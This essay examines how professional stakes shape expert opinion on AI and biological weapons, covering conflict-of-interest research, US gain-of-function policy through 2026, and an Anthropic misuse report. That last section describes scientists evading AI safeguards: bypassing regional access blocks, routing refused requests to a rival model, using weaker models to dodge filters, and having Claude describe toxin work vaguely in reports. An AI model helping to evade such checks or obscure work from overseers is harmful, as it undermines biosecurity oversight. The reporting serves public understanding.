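# Professional stakes of life scientists and biodefense specialists in the debate over AI and biological weapons

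## Who the specialists are and how a stake can bias a judgment

AI-bio risk is the risk that AI systems help someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or toxin. People disagree about how large this risk is, and above all about uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person beyond what they would have without it, for example with internet search alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a powerful model gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Sceptics answer that a lack of intelligence was not what held attackers back. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack of modern times is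 still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The two sides may also have different kinds of AI in mind. A general chatbot gathers and explains what people already know. A biological AI model, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, learns from sequences, structures or other biological data and can help design something new, but a layperson can hardly use it without help.

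Outsiders cannot settle this for themselves. No AI-enabled attack on the scale Amodei fears has happened, so any assessment depends on judgment about laboratory skill, what models can do and what attackers want. Few people have the background to make that judgment, and those who do disagree. Around the time of the AI summit that Rishi Sunak hosted as British prime minister, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed a group of biosecurity experts and published their replies as *Anonymous answers*. One thought ChatGPT posed no threat at all. Another thought that work once expected to take decades, such as designing novel pathogens, might now take months or years. A third guessed that only a small group of people worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the problem. Both the models and the experts' views may have changed considerably since then, but legislators who have to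 choose between such opinions still have little way to check them.

### The groups and what they have at stake

Virologists and other life scientists know pathogens firsthand. Some of their work is dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but produces results that could also help someone cause harm. In 2017, for example, scientists used made-to-order DNA to rebuild the horsepox virus, which is harmless to humans but closely related to smallpox. The most contested kind of dual-use work is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. The dispute is over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Security rules determine which of these experiments may go ahead, and therefore which laboratories keep their grants.

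Arms-control officials and scholars approach the subject through treaties and the history of weapons programmes. Their stake is mostly in their mandate and authority, that is, in whether governments use their institutions and their reading of that history as a guide to the new threat. Biodefense contractors and government laboratories have a stake in their funding. Biodefense is government and industry work to detect, prevent and treat the effects of biological attack, and demand for it depends on how likely governments think an attack is.

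The newest group works on biosecurity, meaning measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents. Some work at AI companies, and others at non-profits and policy institutes, many of which depend on grants. The specialists Transformer quoted include staff of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, and of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Many in this group favour DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and what they want.

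A professional stake is anything a specialist's career or institution gains or loses by the outcome of a debate, whether money, access, authority, mandate or reputation. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest such as this could unduly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* sets out the definition adopted by the US Institute of Medicine, under which a conflict depends on the circumstances and implies nothing about anyone's character. Money does not necessarily corrupt judgment more than ambition or loyalty does, but policies concentrate on it because it is easier to measure and regulate.

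The same stake can create a conflict in one task and none in another. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen et al., 2026) gives the example of a surgeon with shares in a hip-prosthesis company, who has a conflict when she writes a guideline on hip osteoarthritis but not when she reviews a manuscript on foot ulcers. The paper sorts interests that are not mainly financial into professional (the standing of one's professional group), intellectual (attachment to one's own theory), ideological and personal. All four kinds appear in the debate over AI and biological weapons.

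### Four routes from stake to opinion

A stake can bias a field's judgment through who enters the field, before anyone has looked at the evidence. People apply for jobs preventing engineered pandemics if they think such pandemics are likely, and people who think the idea is far-fetched find other work. A poll of the field will therefore overstate how worried a neutral biologist would be, even if everyone in the field is sincere.

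Motivated reasoning happens within one person's thinking. A scientist looks harder for flaws in a study that would close her laboratory than in one that would keep it open, and she may not notice the difference. The National Academies chapter cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, perhaps without the person being aware of it.

Whoever frames the question limits the answers before anyone gathers evidence or reasons about it. Most evaluations of AI-bio risk test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. An evaluator who tests only the laboratory part can report on it accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of the overall risk.

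Finally, a stake can keep people silent. An employee who doubts the company's position on safety may avoid the subject without writing anything false. 80,000 Hours offered its interviewees anonymity so they would feel comfortable speaking candidly, which suggests that at least some would have said less under their own names.

### What medicine has measured

The best quantitative evidence that interests shift expert conclusions comes from medicine, where researchers can compare large numbers of studies by who paid for them. The standard work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, found in searches up to 2015, that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results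 more often (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions more often (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98).

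Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how trials allocated patients, and sponsored trials were, if anything, better at blinding (concealing who received which treatment). The bias must therefore come from something the usual quality checks do not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible sources the reviewers suggested, including the framing of questions, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

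Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, isolated the effect of sponsorship. Different parties often test the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other, so she could compare results for the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial, and the observable features of the trials did not account for the difference. When she added unpublished trials, most of the effect disappeared, as Drug Discovery News reported. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when they came out well, which explained most of the effect.

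One weakness of the Cochrane figures is that sponsored and independent studies may differ in more than their funding. Companies might, for example, pick more promising drugs to test. The closest thing to an update, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues, 2023), addresses this by comparing similar trials within the same meta-analysis. It covered 2,725 trials and expressed the result as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. Overall, it found no significant association (0.95, 0.85 to 1.06). When the researchers split the evidence, commercial funding as such showed no exaggeration (1.06, 0.95 to 1.17), but trials at high risk of influence by the funder exaggerated effects by about 12% (0.88, 0.79 to 0.97). They had planned this split in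 advance but still call for confirmation.

A larger project called COMFIT may confirm this. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, describe a database of 4,936 trials and give a figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which they label preliminary and not the primary analysis. In its *Annual Report 2025*, Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the research centre behind the project, expected the main publication in 2026. A cruder count in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also suggests that industry control matters. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

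Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) is closer to the question of opinions about risk than research on trials is, because it covers what experts recommend. Across guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, financial conflicts were associated with favourable recommendations, at a combined ratio of 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). For opinion pieces alone, the format most like the public debate on AI and biology, the ratio was 2.62, but the interval of 0.91 to 7.55 is consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. Fifteen of the 21 studies were also at risk of confounding.

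### Why the medical evidence transfers only in part

In a drug trial, everyone knows which result the sponsor wants, and researchers can count patient outcomes. Neither is true of a forecast about an attack that has not happened. Nobody can measure how much interested forecasters exaggerate, because there is no outcome to compare their forecasts with. Nor can anyone add the unvoiced opinions, as Oostrom added unpublished trials, because experts do not register their opinions before deciding whether to voice them.

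The interests also differ, because medical researchers have mostly studied company money, whereas much of what is at stake for a treaty official or a virologist is mandate, access or standing. The evidence on interests of that kind is thin. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues describe a small number of observational studies of uneven quality, with results that other researchers have rarely replicated. The 2020 Cochrane review found only one study of specialty interests in guidelines. In that study, panels that included radiologists recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as panels without them, but it covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) is compatible with no effect.

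The ratio of 1.34 still gives a sense of proportion. Taken at face value, it means that roughly three in four of the favourable conclusions in sponsored studies would also have been favourable at the independent rate. Bias of that size matters a great deal to someone choosing a drug, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss everything an interested expert says.

### Why a stake does not refute an argument

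An argument should be judged on its premises and evidence, and a virologist who has a grant can still be right about viruses. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, goes further and asks researchers to abandon the notion of funding bias, so that private research is not stigmatised for its origin alone. The results of Nejstgaard and colleagues (2023) partly support this position. Funding itself showed no effect in their data, but the funder's opportunity to influence the trial did, which is a good reason to ask who controlled the research question, the analysis and the decision to publish.

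The opposite request, to judge an expert's argument and ignore the expert's interests, fails because many of the people affected by the judgment cannot assess it, a point made in the National Academies chapter. Those who can assess it may do so only after the damage has occurred. They usually cannot establish the expert's motives either. A stake is therefore best treated as a reason to check the judgment more carefully, and it deserves more weight when outsiders are less able to check.

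The same stake can also bias a judgment in either direction. An AI company that warns about its own models advertises their power and may favour rules that burden its rivals more, but it also invites regulation and frightens customers. Alarm about AI can bring a virologist money for vaccines and surveillance, but also new restrictions on laboratory work. A historian of weapons programmes gains an audience from a new threat but loses authority if AI makes the old lessons obsolete. A critic can therefore attribute either alarm or scepticism to the same stake, so the stake alone doesn't explain why a specialist holds one opinion rather than the other.

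### Four questions for each case

Anyone who suspects that a stake is at work can guard against this by putting the same four questions to each case, in this order:

1. What does the stake predict? The answer has to come before a look at what people said, and if the stake points both ways it predicts nothing.
2. What did people in that position actually say?
3. What else would explain it? Training and daily experience often line up with interest, since people tend to know most about the thing they are paid to do.
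4. Who spoke against their own interest? A statement against interest is a claim that costs its author's own side something, and so is harder to explain by the author's stake.

One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours shows how hard it can be to tell whether a view comes from a professional stake or from expertise. The expert called the chatbot threat "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", worried instead about biological AI models, and wanted the federal government to pay for better DNA synthesis screening, referring to current screening as the "screening that we do". If "we" means the expert's own employer, a professional stake could explain all of these views. Expertise could explain them too, since someone who checks DNA orders for a living would be among the first to see where the checks fall short. The expert also conceded that today's screening would soon be inadequate. This is awkward for a screener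 to admit, which would normally make it more credible, but it is also the best available argument for the funding.

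## The dispute over gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Much of what virologists stand to gain or lose in the debate over AI goes back to an older dispute about their own experiments. It began in 2011, when two teams tried to publish studies in which they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects humans, so the studies suggested that the virus could become capable of causing a pandemic.

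### From the ferret studies to the first funding pause

Supporters of the experiments argued that health authorities who knew which changes to look for could spot a dangerous strain earlier and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, and that others could use the papers to make it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use research, at first asked the journals to withhold key details. In 2012 it changed its mind and supported publication, though its members split over Fouchier's paper. Flu researchers had meanwhile declared a voluntary moratorium on such work. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson recalls in *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* that it did not last long.

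In 2014, after several safety lapses at US government laboratories, two rival groups formed. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks and benefits objectively. Scientists for Science, which included many virologists, answered that laboratories could do such work safely under the existing rules. Later that year the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, lifted the pause in December 2017. It also added a layer of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

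The two groups disagreed about power as well as risk. If the existing rules were judged good enough, funders and local biosafety committees would keep deciding which experiments went ahead, and scientists have a strong voice in both. An outside assessment would take away some of that control.

They also disagreed about the benefits, and that argument continues. In *More ASM propaganda*, Wain-Hobson argues that the ferret studies did not deliver what was promised, because they did not predict the next pandemic, COVID-19. This is a weak test, since a coronavirus pandemic is little evidence of whether flu experiments help against flu. A fairer test would be whether the studies have improved surveillance or vaccines for H5N1.

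### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that he implied gain-of-function work could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. For virologists, this accusation was much more serious than the one in 2011, when critics warned that an experiment might start a pandemic.

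The order came one day before a Biden-era policy on the same kinds of research was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for that policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Until then, agencies were to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. They were also to stop funding it in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. The science office also had to draw up a strategy for research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

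NIH moved quickly, announcing on 7 May that it would no longer accept applications for such research. In June it began to suspend existing projects. The June notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, applied even to collaborations that NIH did not fund. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but did not appear until the following July, when a suspension that should have lasted about four months had already lasted more than a year.

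### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and NIH released it on 28 July. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of named pathogens. The new one applies to work with any biological agent, a term broad enough to cover almost anything infectious that can harm a living organism. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

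1. more harmful effects from the agent
2. weaker immunity to it, or less effective vaccines
3. resistance to treatment or prevention, or escape from detection
4. greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread
5. a change in the hosts or tissues it infects
6. a human, animal or plant population that is more susceptible to it
7. the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

The first category includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. The ban's second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a costly loss of agricultural trade.

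Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, if a new review body finds that it does not fall under the ban. The category therefore determines whether a project is illegal to fund or only slow to approve. A project falls under the ban if the risk of a listed outcome is "substantial", which the policy does not define. It counts as potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Reviewers acting in good faith could easily classify the same experiment differently.

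The policy treats purely computational research more leniently. A scientist may develop models and software, or use them to design new forms of biological agents, and keep federal funding as long as no country, institution or person of concern takes part. The ban applies only when someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. For now, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration had warned a year earlier, in its AI Action Plan, that AI could create new ways to make pathogens.

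There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the designer and the virologist face very different rules. If information about a dangerous agent is a hazard, as the critics of the ferret papers believed, a computer-generated design can be hazardous before anyone makes it. The policy seems to reflect part of this view, since it lists an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences of laboratory research.

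### Who reviews the research, and what happens to violators

Under the new policy, the scientist who leads a project must decide whether it might qualify as dangerous or potentially dangerous and attest to that decision in writing. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the case goes to a single independent body for the whole government, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work raised no such concern.

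*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents these independent assessments as part of a "paradigm shift" in oversight. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, had promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing, so he has a political stake in the policy's success. It is unclear how independent the new body will be. The funding agencies set it up, government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, and its decisions are recommendations to the agencies. The Executive Office of the President has the final say over how each agency carries out the policy. Biosafety advocates had wanted oversight outside the department that pays for the research, but Reason (2025) pointed out that this would take an act of Congress.

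Members of the local committees and the national body must have no conflicts of interest. This will be hard to arrange, because the people best able to judge an experiment on a virus tend to work on similar viruses. A university's reviewers also share an employer with the applicant. That used to be a reason to suspect them of leniency, since a grant brings the university money. Now that the university can suffer for a scientist's violation, they may be too cautious instead.

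A scientist who discovers that a project may have become banned research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result, and their institutions, may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Grant recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. To win a case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, the government has to show that a false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the payment. The new clause makes this easier to argue. A legal analysis published by Mondaq therefore warns institutions that a wrong certification could expose them to claims under the act.

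### The paused projects and the missing guidance

NIH says that 40 projects it suspended in 2025 will stay on hold for now (Sara Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, *Science*, 2026; published in Chinese by Huxiu as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). About half involve tuberculosis. Most specialists do not think it is likely to cause an explosive epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the others concern antibodies and do not use pathogens directly.

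These suspensions are only indirect evidence about the 2026 policy because they show how officials interpreted the 2025 order, which defined the research differently. Tuberculosis experiments that involve drug resistance might fall within the third of the seven outcomes, but many should escape the ban because they could hardly cause the large-scale harm that the second condition requires. That will depend on how agencies apply the policy.

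In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that accompanied the release, NIH promised guidance within 120 days and said it would lift the suspension once the guidance and the new review body were in place. (The policy itself gives agencies 180 days in one passage and 120 in another.) The 120 days ran out on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list with entries as late as 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. NIH also took comments until October on a draft of a separate biosafety policy that would extend its oversight to a wider range of hazardous research.

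### The microbiologists' case against pauses

The American Society for Microbiology is the main professional body for the scientists affected and publishes many of the journals in which they report their work. It responded to the order within a day. The society's *Pausing Research Not a Path to Better Biosafety & Biosecurity* (2025) accepts that pathogen research needs oversight but calls a pause disproportionate. It mainly argues that research cannot simply stop and restart, because talented people leave a field when they cannot rely on working in it, and a country that needs them in an outbreak will not get them back quickly. The society also pointed out that the president was proposing to cut the NIH budget by 44%, which would make it harder to pay for safe laboratories and trained staff.

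In July 2025 the society wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations. The letter, *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), gives more specific evidence. It describes stop-work orders against experiments that tuberculosis researchers had carried out safely for more than 40 years, and reports that agency staff disagreed about what the order meant. The signatories include professional societies and research institutes whose members depend on grants, but also groups such as Treatment Action Group and Families Fighting Flu. A patient group wants new treatments and has no laboratory to protect, so its support is harder to explain by professional interest.

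A professional society has an obvious stake in this dispute, and the letter ends with a request for "robust funding". That doesn't make its account of the tuberculosis projects wrong, and the *Science* article also reports that tuberculosis accounts for about half of the paused projects. The society's claim that existing oversight is adequate is harder to check, because a record of safe work provides little evidence about the risk of a very unlikely accident that could kill millions.

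The society raised similar objections to the new policy in *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), complaining that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high and the difference between banned and "potential" research is unclear.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further, telling Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. The policy could plausibly have that effect. Gronvall points out that researchers often cannot predict how an experiment will turn out, which is why they do it. A scientist who misjudges a borderline project could lose five years of funding, while one who picks a safer subject risks nothing under the policy, so even scientists with harmless projects have reason to avoid subjects that come close to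 what the policy restricts. The evidence that the government intended this is weaker. The U.S. government expressly allows for the development of medical countermeasures, and a badly drafted rule could deter research without anyone having wanted that.

### Support for tighter rules from inside the field

Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has argued for stricter government controls for years, but he told Reardon that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall both worry that vague wording will hold back research that carries little risk. His complaint about the wording deserves more weight than the same complaint from the American Society for Microbiology, because criticizing a tough policy works against his own advocacy.

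Wain-Hobson supports the ban without such reservations. He is a virologist who made his career at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and since January 2024 he has written weekly essays for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against dangerous gain-of-function research. In his essay on the 2026 policy, he answers the charge of vagueness by noting that most of the seven categories already appeared in the Fink report, a well-known 2004 study of dual-use biology. He also approves of making the lead scientist responsible, because that person understands the experiment better than any official, and he asks why NIH would want to chill research it pays for.

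Wain-Hobson's reply on vagueness is only partly convincing. Familiar categories help if they lead only to closer review of a proposal, but they need much more precise definitions once a ban and a five-year exclusion depend on them. He also cites the society's own statement that experiments of real concern are an "extremely small subset" of gain-of-function work, and argues that, if so, banning them should hardly disturb American microbiology. This argument would be strong if officials restricted only that subset, but the tuberculosis suspensions suggest that they have gone beyond it.

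He accuses the society of defending privilege, and he suggests that universities approve dangerous proposals in the hope of collecting overheads, the share of a grant that goes to the institution. Neither charge about motive shows that the definitions are clear or the penalties fair. He also has an interest of his own, since he has built a public role on opposing this research. And because he has made his career in France, he has less to lose from a US funding ban than an American virologist does. Still, his support is more telling than an outsider's, because he is asking for restrictions on his own discipline and wants European governments to follow the American example.

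### What virologists stand to gain or lose

Grants are the most visible stake, although the ban is only a small part of the recent pressure on them. According to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review, NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, before judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. That is far more than the 40 paused projects. For most microbiologists, general budget cuts, including those to federal biodefense programmes, are probably a greater danger than the ban. The ban matters more to the minority whose whole subject it covers.

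Careers are at risk because few academic laboratories could survive five years without federal money. Even a shorter suspension can be ruinous for a doctoral student or junior researcher who needs results to find the next job.

The policy also affects publication, the subject of the original dispute. It encourages journals to consider stricter reviews for manuscripts on potentially dangerous research, and scientists may have to warn a publisher about such work before submitting it. This is a problem for scientists, who advance by publishing, and for the American Society for Microbiology as a publisher.

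The dispute is also about who decides which experiments go ahead. Scientists still make the first judgment about their own projects, but they are now legally accountable for it and no longer have much influence over the final decision. Even scientists who never intend to do a banned experiment may resent this, because whoever defines dangerous research today can widen the definition later.

### Two opposite predictions about AI

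One would expect people with these stakes to play down the danger of published knowledge. AI models learn about pathogens partly from virologists' papers. If a chatbot can turn those papers into practical help for an attacker, the papers are part of the hazard, and the case for withholding details is stronger than it was in 2011. A virologist who wants to keep publishing therefore has reason to favor the view that laboratory skill is the real obstacle and that a model which repeats the literature adds little.

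But the same people might also welcome concern about AI, because it directs suspicion, and perhaps regulation, away from their laboratories and towards AI companies. Since COVID-19, virologists have had to answer the accusation that their field caused the pandemic. Those who have to justify every borderline experiment may feel, with some reason, that a government is scrutinizing the wrong people if it leaves computational design almost unregulated.

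A virologist's professional stake could therefore favor either view of AI as a whole, but it should make some combinations of opinions more likely than others. The most convenient position for a virologist would be that AI is dangerous and the published literature is harmless. This is hard to defend for chatbots, which draw much of their knowledge from that literature, but easier for biological AI models that can design something new. Anyone who holds this position about chatbots should be able to explain what they add to the published papers.

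The least convenient position is that the papers are a danger and journals should publish less. Wain-Hobson comes close to it when he complains that rogue states can learn how to make weapons from published experiments. The view that AI adds little because viruses are difficult to work with falls in between. That view suits virologists, but they may also hold it because they have spent years watching experiments fail. Both explanations have to be considered when reading the comments several of them made on a report by Anthropic in September 2026.

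## Anthropic's September 2026 report and the virologists' response

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September and covers eight months of misuse, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. The biology chapter describes five cases in which scientists used the company's chatbot, Claude, for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no private firm had previously published such evidence about its own products. Anthropic wrote that the users in all five cases had bypassed the controls that block access from countries it does not serve. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

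### The five cases

One investigation began in May 2026, when an automated filter stopped Claude from helping with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

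Another researcher used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals, also the subject of the 2011 ferret studies. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such requests, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had given "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Few scientists would call study design clerical, so this description may understate Claude's help, in Anthropic's favor.

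In a case involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, a reseller's customer used the much more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filter let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene. Anthropic concedes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the gene's function.

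The last two cases concern toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other drugs, but some of the molecules could also be the basis for paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The filter hardly interfered with either researcher, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess expert work on new compounds.

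Press reports made this sound more like a foiled attack than it was. In the *New York Times* story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Dustin Volz wrote that the company had disrupted "several potential plots". The filter did stop the chikungunya application and keep the bird-flu researcher from using the better models, but the other three users got most of what they asked for before Anthropic closed their accounts. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they were in a region it doesn't serve. A scientist doing the same work in a country it serves would not have broken that rule.

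### What the cases can and cannot show

Anthropic called these people working scientists and did not assert that any of them intended harm. It took the cases as evidence that laboratories linked to "state actors of concern" want its models and routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It searched 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such work is.

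The cases are weak evidence about uplift because all five users appear to have been trained scientists, whereas Amodei's warning is about average people who could not do such work on their own. A chatbot that drafts a grant application in an hour saves time for someone who already runs a high-containment laboratory, but it does not give a layperson a laboratory or the skill to work in one. The cases do show that specialists found Claude useful enough to go to some trouble to use it.

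Anthropic's reasoning about intent is harder to accept. It argues that sophisticated actors hide their purpose behind plausible research, and that the researchers may not know that purpose themselves. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most scientists believed their work was basic or defensive. The precedent is real, but if innocent-looking research may conceal a weapons programme without the researcher's knowledge, virologists cannot clear themselves by anything they type into a chatbot and would need evidence from elsewhere.

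Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told the infectious-disease physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, how he would assess whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He would look at the researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other sign that the country has an active programme. Anthropic may know some of this, but it withheld the details that would let outsiders check. Koblentz said nobody can determine whether there was a link without them. All the pathogens in question already cause disease somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases.

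### How the specialists reacted

Kristian Andersen, a virologist known for a 2020 paper that argued against a laboratory origin for COVID-19, called the work "just basic research" in a *Science* news story that Wain-Hobson quotes. Andersen also objected that companies like Anthropic can decide which research is too dangerous and "just shut it down". Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no example of work that scientists could not have done without AI. But he conceded that AI makes the methods accessible to more people, which raises the risk of misuse. He also saw a very real risk that someone would discover entirely new ways to make viruses more virulent.

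Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that current chatbots do not greatly change the threat of biological weapons, although AI models that specialise in biology might.

The strongest reactions came from former government officials. Andrew Weber, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told Volz that these were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both went well beyond Anthropic's claims. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in the same article that the company did not know whether anyone meant to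 turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them. But he worried that it had done so voluntarily, since no US policy requires anyone to assess AI models for such risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens (*How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026) that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

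Gounder was also alarmed, and titled one section of her article "I am very, very worried". Wain-Hobson attributes very similar words to Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so it is unclear whether she or Esvelt wrote the passage he quotes. The writer saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but feared the consequences of one while the country depended on foreign raw materials for its drugs and vaccines and the public was losing trust in the CDC. Esvelt (2025) did write, in slides for California legislators, that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would increasingly worsen weaknesses in biosecurity.

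Many of these opinions are compatible. The chikungunya project can be basic research, as Andersen said, and Weber can still object to a hostile state's military institute doing it with American help. Eloit was judging whether these particular scientists needed AI, and Inglesby was judging whether anyone other than the company was checking. Only Weber and Koblentz clearly contradict each other. Weber said that the users were developing weapons, while Koblentz said that nobody could tell, and Koblentz is right on the published evidence.

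### Did academics play the danger down?

In Wain-Hobson's simpler reading of the *Science* story, people with a background in security or public health tended to see the danger, while academics tended to play it down. If he is right, that would support explaining opinions by professional stakes, because academic biologists would bear the burden of tighter controls on research.

The named specialists' reactions fit this only loosely. Andersen clearly fits it, and Endy partly does. Esvelt does not, since he is an academic biologist who has long warned about AI. Koblentz studies biodefense, so he should have been alarmed, but he was among the most cautious. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity was also cautious, telling Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European colleagues. Koblentz, Inglesby, Endy and Esvelt all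 work at universities, so "academic" is a poor label for one side.

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Weber and Monarez, the two former officials in the *New York Times* story, were the most alarmed, and the virologists who did not campaign against gain-of-function research were among the least alarmed. But that is only two people on each side. Journalists also chose whom to call, and both Weber and Monarez had read the report before its release, which made them likely to appear in early coverage. Wain-Hobson himself complains that virologists said "precious little" in public. He suspects that they need permission to speak but offers no evidence. They may have had little to say about experiments whose details Anthropic had removed.

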